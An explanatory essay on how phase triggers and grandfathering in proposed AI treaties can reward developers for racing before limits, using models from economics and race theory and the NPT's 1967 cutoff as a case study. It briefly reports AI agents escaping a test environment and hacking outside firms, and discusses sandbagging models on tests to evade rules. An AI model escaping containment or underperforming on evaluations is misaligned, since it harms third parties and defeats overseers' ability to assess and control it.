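# Grandfathering and the incentive to race before a limit: how triggers in phased AI agreements can reward speed

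## What phase triggers and grandfathering are

A phased agreement starts with light duties and adds heavier ones in steps. A phase trigger is the condition that starts the next step, which may be a date, a measured level or an event. When a heavier duty takes effect, drafters often exempt parties that already have what it restricts, which is called grandfathering. Both devices are common and there are good reasons for each, but together they can reward parties for speeding up shortly before the agreement starts to slow them down. This problem is old in arms control and environmental law, and anyone drafting a limit on the most capable AI systems now faces it too.

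Suppose a treaty announced today would, starting in twelve months, ban its members from training AI models above a certain size but allow continued use of models built before then. Size here means training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The most advanced developer had planned its next model for month fifteen. It now wants that model by month eleven and will probably cut testing to save the four months. It may also train an extra model or two, since doing so after the ban starts would be illegal. A second developer has enough chips to train a model above the limit but had seen no commercial reason to do so this year. Now it has one, because it won't be allowed to later. A third developer can't train such a model within twelve months, however much it spends. It will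 lobby for a later date or for a ban that also covers existing models, and if it gets neither, its government may wonder why it should sign. The drafters gave a year's notice so that everyone could adjust calmly, but the notice gives the first two developers a reason to hurry. These incentives exist even if none of the developers wants a race or doubts that the ban is wise.

The case is invented, but a real draft comes close to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Models that predate the treaty's entry into force would stay usable, but any further training run could use at most 10^23 FLOP. Banning their use would be impractical. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP, and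 nobody could stop people from running many of them because their developers had released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

Not every large model is public, though. The open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A company that kept a model of that size private would have one trained with five times the compute a newcomer could ordinarily use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and at that pace the newcomer would catch up in about a year and a half. But their treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would slow this progress. The draft contains no twelve-month notice, but treaties take time to negotiate, and a developer that saw this one coming would know to finish its large training runs before it entered into force.

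### Why AI roadmaps have phases

Governments cannot yet check the strictest rules on AI, and they do not trust each other enough to sign them unchecked. So most roadmaps start with talks, move to transparency and only then reach verified limits. Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path, in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and with tracking where AI chips are. Later they exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other before large training runs. They negotiate the ban and test ways of verifying it only after these steps. Arms control has usually followed this order, and the early steps can begin before there is political will for the last one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts national rules in a similar order: risk assessments before big training runs, then better security,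 then usage reports and audits of data centres.

The drawback of going step by step is that anyone who reads the roadmap learns roughly what governments will restrict, and in what order, possibly years ahead.

### What can serve as a trigger

A calendar date is the easiest trigger to verify and also the easiest to prepare for. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) graded conditions that might relax a cap on training compute (triggers can loosen rules as well as tighten them). Finke rated a fixed time limit high on verifiability but low on accuracy, meaning how well it tracks whether the danger has been dealt with. Developers who are sure that a limit will lapse can spend its last months preparing to move fast once it ends. If they know when a limit will begin, they can race before it takes effect.

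Training compute is a measured level that a developer can estimate before training begins, and inspectors can compare the estimate with the chips in the building. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The proxy becomes less reliable if the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, because a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP will then allow a more capable model every year.

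A trigger can also be based on measured capability, which is closer to what people worry about. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the government score models on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. The government would then adjust how much of their compute companies must keep away from developing new models. Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes and criticises a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for "common limits" based partly on this loss. All such scores are available only after at least some of the training, so by the time a test shows that a model is over the limit, the model already exists and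 someone has to decide whether its owner may keep it.

Nobody can know in advance when an incident will trigger a phase. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. A small version of this happened in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. The pause applied only to OpenAI, whereas a treaty with an incident trigger would have bound its competitors too.

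No one knows when an incident will happen, so companies can't time a rush to it, though a company that expects one eventually has a mild reason to be ahead when it happens. Manipulation is the greater worry. Finke points out that if a limit can be loosened only after a period without incidents, someone who wants to keep the limit can stage an incident. It may also be unclear whether to blame an incident on the AI system or the person who used it.

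### Exemptions, allowances and ceilings

Grandfathering means exempting from a new rule those who already had the thing it restricts, or did the activity, when the rule came in. A landlord who bans dogs but lets current tenants keep theirs is grandfathering those dogs. If the exemption covers only dogs that tenants had registered by 1 March, then 1 March is the cutoff date, the date by which a party must have done something to count as an existing holder. If the landlord doesn't put up the notice until 10 March, the cutoff is backdated, so tenants can't get a dog after seeing the notice and still qualify for the exemption.

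Some rules set allowances instead of granting exemptions. In a drought, for example, a water company may allow each household 80 percent of what it used last summer. Last summer's use is then the baseline, the past quantity used to set a party's future allowance. A family that watered its lawn every evening is allowed more water than one that let its lawn go brown. A common ceiling, by contrast, is one limit for every party regardless of past or current levels, just as a motorway speed limit is the same for a sports car and an old van.

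Lock-in occurs when a rule preserves, for years, the ranking that existed when it was adopted. Suppose a street market gives the pitches by the entrance to whoever stood there in its first year and lets them pass the pitches on to their children. Decades later the same families still have the best spots, even if newcomers sell better goods. Exemptions and baselines can both produce lock-in. A common ceiling can too, if those who reached it first have since gained customers or knowledge that the others cannot now get.

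Parties can also agree to a standstill, a promise not to change the existing situation while they negotiate. For example, two neighbours arguing about a fence might agree that neither will build until they have settled the dispute.

### Four rewards for hurrying

In a rush to qualify, parties hurry to cross a line before a cutoff to gain exempt or privileged status. This can happen only if the cutoff is still in the future and those who meet it get something that latecomers cannot have. Crossing once is enough, so the second developer in the opening case needs only one model above the line and would gain little from another. The most famous line between holders of a privileged status and everyone else is in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

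A last-minute surge is a burst of an activity, or stockpiling for it, just before a ban or limit. The amount done or stockpiled matters, and it needs no special status. People who fill a trolley with old-fashioned light bulbs in the week before shops must stop selling them simply want the bulbs. The leading developer's spare models are a surge in this sense. AI Futures Project raises the less obvious possibility that, under a temporary pause on improving models, companies might generate training data early and keep it for later, which would complete part of the work the pause should have delayed.

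A party can gain by inflating its baseline when its future allowance depends on its past activity. Suppose an agreement lets each developer use, every year, 80 percent of the compute it used for training in the year before signature. A developer that used 100 units gets 80. If it had used 150, including 50 on runs it did not need, it would get 120, which is more than the 100 it originally wanted. The extra runs may have no value except to raise the baseline.

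Climbing to a common ceiling seems the mildest of the four. The leader has to stop at the ceiling, while everyone else may continue up to it and perhaps treat it as a target. Whether they hurry depends on what they gain by arriving early. If the ceiling never moves, they can take their time, unless the first to arrive win customers that later ones cannot win back. Finke, however, envisages gradual increases, each made once some condition is met. In that case, a developer already at the ceiling, with chips and staff waiting, will be the first to go higher each time the ceiling rises.

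One announcement can create more than one of these rewards, as in the opening case, and removing one may leave another in place. For example, backdating the cutoff would end the second developer's rush to qualify but would not stop anyone from stockpiling data.

### Staying below a line

Some triggers instead reward staying below a threshold. If an employer's obligations begin at fifty staff, a firm with forty-nine may hesitate to hire another. An AI developer might likewise make its models underperform on tests to avoid triggering stricter rules, a practice known as sandbagging. AI Futures Project considers it likely that auditors could detect this, for example by training the model further on the tested tasks to see how well it can do them.

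It may be possible to game a measure without deliberately failing a test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably score badly at predicting ordinary text, and so look weaker than it is.

Developers could try the same trick with hardware. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) has to go into a monitored facility. The draft expressly forbids splitting up a larger group to escape the rule. Staying below a threshold is roughly what the drafters hoped developers would do, but a developer that only appears to do so is still racing and has become harder to monitor.

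### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

These questions have become urgent because people who build the most capable models have begun asking for a way to slow down. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable AI models of their time, published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on the governance and technical tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

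The signers wanted the option to buy time, which Nolan (2026) describes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An early copy of the letter carries 1,171 names, Nolan reported more than 1,200 on 29 July, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. White (2026) reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow* that by mid-September major developers had backed a further call from Amodei to slow the pace, and that policymakers' reactions were mixed.

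The letter names no limit, starting date or exemption. Within about a week, members of AI Futures Project said they were confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI fully automates coding. Their median forecasts for that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether pacing should begin immediately. If governments wait for that milestone, developers already know what will trigger the limits and have some idea of how long they have.

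## When it pays to rush: a simple model

Whether a developer hurries to beat an expected limit depends on how likely the limit is, how much hurrying would help, and what an exemption would be worth. A short formula can combine these three factors. The figures in the worked example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real agreement.

### One developer's decision

The second developer in the opening case could train a model above the coming limit but had no plan to do so. Let G be how much more exempt status is worth to this developer than restricted status. Let p be the chance that the agreement takes effect, since the exemption is worth nothing otherwise. Let q be the chance of finishing the model before the cutoff. Rushing raises q by Δq.

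Without rushing, the developer can expect p × q × G from the exemption. With rushing, it can expect p × (q + Δq) × G. The difference is p × Δq × G, so rushing pays if

p × Δq × G > the cost of rushing.

The cost of rushing includes overtime, chips taken away from paying customers, and the developer's own risk of an accident after skipped tests. Anything the early model would earn even without an agreement reduces this cost. Giving up the advantages of waiting adds to it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several advantages of entering a market late, such as being able to copy the pioneer's research and having a clearer idea of what regulators will demand.

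Suppose exempt status is worth $60 million to a developer, the agreement has a 50% chance of taking effect, and rushing raises the chance of finishing in time from zero to 50%. The expected gain from rushing is then 0.5 × 0.5 × $60 million = $15 million. If rushing costs $10 million, the expected net gain is $5 million.

| Situation | p | Δq | G | Gain from rushing | Gain minus a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
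| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 15 | 5 |
| More credible agreement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 60 | 27 | 17 |
| Backdated cutoff | 0.5 | 0 | 60 | 0 | −10 |
| Exemption that soon expires | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.5 | −7.5 |

A more credible agreement causes a bigger rush, which is a problem for negotiators because they want everyone to believe it will happen. With these numbers, nobody rushes while p is below one third, so progress in the talks can start a rush by raising p above that level.

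A backdated cutoff makes Δq zero, because work done today cannot finish a model by a date that has already passed. An exemption that soon expires reduces G. Since the formula multiplies its three terms, drafters who bring either Δq or G close to zero do not need to keep p low.

Δq also shows who will rush. It is close to zero for a developer that will finish in time anyway and for one that can't do so however hard it tries. Developers that would narrowly miss the cutoff at their normal pace have the most to gain from rushing. In the opening case, this includes the leader, which would miss it by three months. Starting the ban six months later would remove the leader's reason to rush, but might give the third developer a chance of finishing in time.

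The formula also works for other rewards for hurrying if a different term replaces Δq × G. For a last-minute surge, that term is the extra amount stockpiled times what each unit will be worth after the ban. For an inflated baseline, it is the extra allowance times the value of each unit of allowance.

### Two developers

Now suppose two developers, A and B, face this choice with the same numbers, and each one's rush causes the other an expected accident harm of 8. For example, a hurried model might break into the other company's systems, or a scandal might drive customers away from the whole industry. The table shows each developer's result compared with neither rushing.

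| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −8, B: 5 |
| **A rushes** | A: 5, B: −8 | A: −3, B: −3 |

If B waits, A does better by rushing (5 instead of 0). If B rushes, A still does better by rushing (−3 instead of −8). The same holds for B, so both rush and end at −3, although both would have been better off if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The accident harm doesn't affect either decision, because whether a developer suffers it depends only on what the other does. If the harm were 80 instead of 8, both would still rush, and both would end at −75.

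If the agreement is more credible, the developers may not regret rushing. At p = 0.9, each gets 27 − 10 − 8 = 9, more than if neither had rushed, so they would have no reason to ask for a rule against it. The loss would fall on everyone else, who wanted fewer dangerous models but would get two more just before the limit.

This depends on where the value of the exemption comes from. So far, A's exemption has been worth 60 to A whether or not B has one too. Suppose instead that it is worth 60 only because B lacks one, and that B loses 60 as a result. Each developer still gains 15 by rushing, whatever the other does. But when both rush, the gains and losses from the exemptions cancel out, and each developer is left with the cost of 10 and the accident harm of 8, a total loss of 18. Raising p doesn't help them. Developers who value exemptions mainly for the advantage over each other should therefore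 welcome a rule that stops both from rushing, if they trust it to bind both.

### Where the formula can mislead

The formula treats p as fixed, but rushing may lower it. If other governments can see a developer building what negotiators are trying to ban, they may walk out of the talks. Suppose rushing lowers p from 0.5 to 0.3. The gain then falls from 15 to 9, which is less than the cost, so the developer should wait. This restrains only developers that want the agreement or don't mind it. A developer that would rather have no agreement has an extra reason to rush. And if there are many developers, each may think its own conduct will hardly affect the talks, and rush anyway.

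Backdating also has a weakness, because it removes the reward only for work done after the announcement. Developers who expect a backdated cutoff may start rushing as soon as talks seem likely, hoping to qualify under whatever date the drafters pick. Rushing would help them less because they would be guessing at the date. If it raises their chance of qualifying by 0.2, the gain is only 6 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9 it is 10.8, just enough to cover the cost.

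Some developers may be unable to speed up because they are already racing as fast as they can for commercial reasons. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much faster they could go. Gan, an economist, models the period between AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, labs in the model put half of their compute into making models more capable, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers, and they get through the period in 18 months. Gan's formula implies that a lab that moved all its customers' compute to capability research would save only a little over three months, because research speeds up much less than in proportion to compute.

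Three months could still be enough to beat a cutoff. But a company can't abandon all its customers, and the other obvious way to save time is to cut testing. So a leader that is already racing may be able to speed up only a little, and it may do so by cutting safety work.

### What economists say about announced rules

The best-known theory of this kind of hurry concerns fossil fuels. If governments announce climate policies that will reduce demand for oil, oil owners may pump and sell more of it now, which speeds up global warming. In *The Green Paradox*, Sinn (2015) uses a "price wedge" to explain when this should happen. The wedge is the difference between the price an owner would have received without the policy and the price it would get under the policy if nobody changed their extraction plans. Owners sell earlier if the present value of the wedge grows over time, later if it shrinks,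 and as planned if it stays constant.

For example, at 5 percent interest, losing about $16 a barrel in ten years is as bad as losing $10 a barrel today. An owner who expects the loss to grow from $10 to $30 over the decade should therefore sell now, while one who expects it to stay at $10 should wait. Rules cause a rush when they become much stricter over time, as they do by design in phased agreements, and not just because they are strict.

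Sinn believes that the paradox has already happened, and uses it to explain why oil cost about the same in 2015, after inflation, as before the price jump of 1979. Germany had less than 2 percent of the world's lignite but 17 percent of its extraction, which Sinn attributes to mine owners' fear of the Green Party. This evidence is weak, because Sinn also mentions another reason for owners to hurry, the threat of expropriation in the Middle East, and concedes that there had been very little empirical research on the paradox. Other theorists doubt that the effect always occurs. *The Green Paradox and Learning-by-Doing in the Renewable Energy Sector* finds that a future carbon tax may even lower emissions today, if extraction becomes costlier as it proceeds and a clean substitute becomes cheaper as people use it.

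A barrel of oil sold today can't be sold again in ten years, so part of the oil rush only moves sales earlier. An AI developer that trains an extra model before a ban, however, may increase the total number of dangerous models as well as causing some to be trained earlier.

Sinn's oil owners hurry without being promised any exemption. Legal scholars have studied what exemptions add. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is much like any other business risk, and that markets seem to handle it more efficiently than government relief for those who lose from a new rule. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, explains that one of the main reasons is that people should prepare for a good reform, and relief weakens their incentive to do so. A developer that expects to lose the use of any model above the limit will hesitate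 to train one in the last year before the limit takes effect. If the developer expects an exemption for existing models, it instead has a reason to train one quickly.

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, replies that exemptions are sometimes worth having. Suppose a factory has an old safety device that leaves a 7 percent chance of an accident causing $700,000 of harm. A new $20,000 device would cut the chance to 5 percent. That would reduce expected harm by 2 percent of $700,000, or $14,000, which is less than the device costs, so the factory should keep the old one. A new factory has no device and should install the better one, so only the old factory should be exempt. If the harm turns out to be $900,000, and a $22,000 device would cut the chance to 4 percent, expected harm would fall by $27,000 and the old factory should switch too.

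Shavell agrees with Kaplow that companies need no exemption if they have to pay for all the harm they cause, because they will then replace old equipment whenever it is worth doing. They disagree about cases where the law sets a standard and asks nothing more of companies that meet it, because the regulator then has to decide whether replacing old equipment is worthwhile. A ban above a certain amount of training compute is a standard, so Shavell's argument could apply to AI. But it favours exemptions only while the harm is moderate, so it gives little support for letting existing models run if the reason for banning large models is that one of them might cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues exempt existing models in their draft treaty for practical reasons instead.

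Shavell also considers companies that can choose when to start. One that would otherwise have waited might enter early to obtain exempt status and operate more cheaply later. Shavell concludes that this rush to qualify makes exemptions desirable less often than the factory example suggests.

### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the earliest well-known model of an AI race, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, with no regulator. Each team's capability is set by chance, and each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the less safe it is, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Suppose capability and safety both range from 0 to 1, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If two teams know nothing about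 anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If two teams consider losing only half as bad as a disaster, both choose full safety and the risk falls to zero.

More surprisingly, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent when the two hostile teams know each other's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This is a problem for roadmaps that start with transparency.

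Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment and see how far the other has got. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of a steadily advancing safety threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't respond to each other, which probably explains much of the difference.

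A cutoff date puts developers somewhere between these two cases. They can watch and respond to each other while talks continue, but a developer that held back can no longer qualify once the date has passed, even if a rival rushed. The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest just before the cutoff, when rushing is most tempting. Transparency would help most if it revealed preparations for a large training run early enough for others to react.

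Race length matters too. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies do well. Safe players spend resources on precautions, while unsafe players move faster but risk a setback that makes them lose everything. If the prize is close and large, the outcome depends on how much faster unsafe players move and how likely a setback is. Suppose they move 1.5 times as fast. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive 1.5 times as quickly but setbacks destroy some of them, so the group does better by being safe once the chance of a setback passes 33 percent. But an unsafe player beats every safe one to the whole prize, so unsafe play spreads whenever the chance of a setback is below 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between these two thresholds the dilemma zone, and think regulation is useful only there. When the prize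 is far away, the steady income from each round matters more, and safe players can prevail.

A cutoff can turn a long race into a short one. Even if the most powerful AI is decades away, a permanent exemption that must be secured within the next twelve months is a large near-term prize. The simulation doesn't include such a prize, though. Its only regulation is a fixed chance, in each round, of catching an unsafe player, who then earns nothing for that round.

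A later version of the model, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), lets safe players slow down unsafe ones by giving up some of their own speed. If the prize is large and the punishment is harsh enough to stop both players, safe behaviour prevails throughout the dilemma zone. Where taking risks would be better for everyone, punishment can hold back useful progress, but rewarding safe players avoids this problem. Both punishments and rewards depend on what a player did in the previous round, so nobody can rush to finish before the incentives begin.

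Gan's model of racing labs comes closer to current proposals. Three racing labs finish in 18 months, but a common rule limiting the compute they put into capability research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments by AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a scenario, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures. Removing the contest for commercial leadership would close more than 90 percent of the gap between the two risks, even if each lab still ignored the danger it creates for others. It would close less of the gap if labs were first made to account for that danger, and the average over both orders is 65 percent. This suggests that the competitive part of G deserves at least as much attention as the accident harm. However, each lab in the model divides its compute the same way throughout,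 so it can't speed up in the months before a rule starts.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses "deadline" to mean the longest delay a regulator will accept, not a trigger, and its model leaves out rivals. But its equations can help estimate the value of an exemption. They imply that a lab that stopped capability research for the first twelve months, then resumed with its usual share of compute, would finish only about five months late, because its stock of chips would have kept doubling every six months. A short restriction may therefore delay a developer less than it fears, provided the agreement doesn't also stop it from buying chips.

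Theorists disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would hold developers back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would hit all players. Each player then faces the same expected harm from disaster whether or not it races, so making the disaster worse deters nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a firm that pauses can reduce the danger to itself, and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. A developer rushing to meet a cutoff is closer to the first case if it believes its rivals will build equally dangerous models whatever it does.

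Real people may also rush when the formula implies that rushing isn't worthwhile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove human players toward unsafe development. Developers that are behind schedule for a cutoff might likewise take risks that their chance of qualifying doesn't justify.

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no model of an AI race in which developers foresee a phase trigger and can speed up to beat it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that there have been few attempts to quantify the effects of AI regulation, and that existing models mostly describe arms races or contests with a single winner. A cutoff can have several winners, since every developer that meets it in time may qualify. The closest published match is Shavell's case of a company that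 starts early to get an exemption.

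## The 1967 cutoff in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

A country that tested a nuclear bomb early to gain recognition as a nuclear power would be acting like Shavell's company, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) seems to encourage this. Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that has "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five countries had: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty lets them keep their weapons, while every other member promises never to acquire any.

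The cutoff date gave a lasting privilege to countries that had tested nuclear weapons early. There is little sign that it made any country hurry, mainly because the date had already passed when most governments first saw it.

### How the date got into the treaty

Governments negotiated the treaty mainly in an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. On 24 August 1967 the two chairs submitted identical drafts. They left the article on inspections blank because they could not agree on it, but the drafts already included the definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

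Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, explains in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that the drafters wanted a fixed date because without one, a country that built nuclear weapons after the treaty took effect could have moved into the nuclear class. It could have tested a bomb in 1975, for example, and then joined with the same rights as the United States. The reward for building a bomb would never have expired. A future date would have been little better, because countries close to a bomb would have known how long they had to finish one. The draft's cutoff was nearly eight months in the past, which ruled out both possibilities, so Δq in the earlier formula was zero from the day the draft appeared.

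The US State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, which American embassies presented to other governments, links the choice of 1 January 1967 to the UN General Assembly's urgent appeal late in 1966. The Assembly had asked all states not to do anything that might spread nuclear weapons or hamper an agreement while the talks went on. This non-binding standstill gave governments some warning that a new test would be unwelcome, but no indication that a test by 31 December 1966 would bring special status.

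China first tested a nuclear device in October 1964, and the next new country to test one was India, in May 1974. Any cutoff date between the two would have produced the same list of five nuclear-weapon states.

The definition did not change during the rest of the negotiations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, the General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July. It could enter into force only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it, which took until 5 March 1970, more than three years after the cutoff.

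### Did anyone hurry to beat it?

Because no government could respond to the clause itself, any rush to build a bomb must have come earlier, from a government that expected a treaty and guessed it would favour countries that already had one.

Governments could have made such a guess from 1961 at the latest. That year the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement with different duties for states with and without nuclear weapons. American and Soviet ministers began discussing the idea in March 1962, and both governments published drafts in 1965. An alert government therefore had about five years to foresee the two classes and enter the better one, though only China entered it in that time.

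China is a poor example of a country rushing to qualify. The US State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, an official history, records that by September 1963 the Chinese had openly ruled out joining any treaty of this kind. They tested a year later, and later called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign it. France had tested in 1960, before the Irish resolution, and boycotted the Geneva committee because President de Gaulle considered it a propaganda exercise. Both countries joined only in 1992. Their 24-year delay is only weak evidence that they didn't test to gain recognised status, because the treaty's definition covered them whether or not they signed.

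India is a harder case. It had a nuclear programme, a hostile nuclear neighbour and a seat in the Geneva talks. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, describes a meeting in 1960 at which Prime Minister Nehru asked Homi Bhabha, the head of the programme, how long it would take to build a bomb. Bhabha estimated about a year, and Nehru told him not to build one until he was instructed to.

China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. Bhabha then argued on the radio for an Indian deterrent, and the lower house of parliament debated for two days whether to make nuclear weapons, dividing almost evenly. Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had succeeded Nehru, publicly opposed the bomb, but he gave in when Bhabha proposed a compromise in which India would develop the capacity for a "peaceful nuclear explosive". India had started towards a test more than two years before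 the cutoff, but Weiss attributes this to China rather than to a coming treaty.

India still didn't test in time. Two prime ministers in a row had been reluctant. Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966, and Vikram Sarabhai, who took over the atomic programme, opposed a nuclear explosive. The work was probably also harder than Bhabha had told Nehru, since India's first test came almost ten years after Shastri's decision.

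Meanwhile, Indian diplomats were working for a treaty without a privileged class of states. *NPT@50*, published by the Indian defence research institute IDSA, notes that India asked the UN in October 1964, six days before China's test, to put non-proliferation on its agenda. In 1965 India and other non-aligned countries persuaded the General Assembly that any treaty should balance the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states. If Indian officials believed they could get such a treaty, they had less reason to rush to join the privileged class.

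Israel secretly became able to build a nuclear device in about 1967, according to the Arms Control Association. A secret device would not have qualified Israel as a nuclear-weapon state, because the treaty counts only countries that had exploded one before the cutoff. Israel also fought a war with its neighbours in June of that year, which is a more obvious reason to hurry than the treaty.

Other candidates held back too. In early 1963 the US Defense Department listed eight countries that could probably produce nuclear weapons within ten years: Canada, China, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Of these, only China tested before 1967. Nuclear powers did hurry to test before limits on testing, but they had already exploded a nuclear weapon, which is what the 1967 cutoff required.

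This evidence has gaps. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents, notes that important records remained secret and that nobody had written a comprehensive international history of the negotiations. A government that wanted a bomb partly for the status might also not have recorded that motive. Still, a widespread rush should have left more evidence than one Chinese test with an obvious military purpose.

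### What the near-nuclear states did instead

Some governments that had missed the cutoff tried to keep the option of building a bomb. West Germany and Italy pushed for a treaty that would expire, and West Germany also wanted to be free to develop nuclear technology to just short of a weapon. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, told the Americans that he objected to giving up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years when nobody could know how the region would change. Australia's atomic energy officials were confident they could build a bomb at short notice. Australia signed in 1970 but ratified only in 1973, after a change of government.

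The final text gave these countries room to hedge. Article IV protects every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Weiss notes that this let any state legally pursue enrichment and reprocessing, the two ways of making material for a bomb. Members can also leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. Before the treaty opened for signature, a US State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then withdraw and quickly build weapons. North Korea joined in the 1980s, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections, estimates that nearly 30 states could now develop nuclear weapons.

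The cutoff therefore removed the reward for testing a weapon quickly, but countries could still gain from getting close to having one. A country that does this resembles an AI developer that stays just below a limit on training compute while building up chips and staff, so that it is ready to train larger models if the limit is lifted.

### Two classes of member

Members of the treaty have different duties depending on whether they had built and exploded a nuclear device by the end of 1966. Those that had, the nuclear-weapon states, must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The other members must not make or acquire nuclear weapons, and only they have to accept IAEA inspections under the treaty. According to the treaty text published by the International Peace Institute (2010), they had to start negotiating the inspection arrangements within 180 days of the treaty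 taking effect, or by the day they joined if they joined after that.

The treaty preserves the legal status of the five nuclear-weapon states but does not limit their arsenals, so they remain free to compete with each other. Any of them can build a thousand more warheads without breaking the rules on who may have nuclear weapons, while any other member that acquires even one is in breach.

Changing which countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states is nearly impossible. A third of the members can call a conference to consider an amendment, but adopting it requires a majority of all members. That majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member that sits on the IAEA's board of governors when the amendment circulates. Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block an amendment that would add a sixth or end its own privileges.

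The 1967 draft would have made a successful amendment binding on all parties. Romania objected, and under the final treaty an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. If the members voted to move the cutoff to 1975 so that India could join as a nuclear-weapon state, India would have that status only in its dealings with countries that had ratified the change.

American officials wrote that the non-nuclear states had a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status", according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*. Brazil regarded the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty. India's delegate in Geneva, V.C. Trivedi, compared the nuclear powers to a seventeenth-century Indian emperor who banned drinking although he was a drunkard himself.

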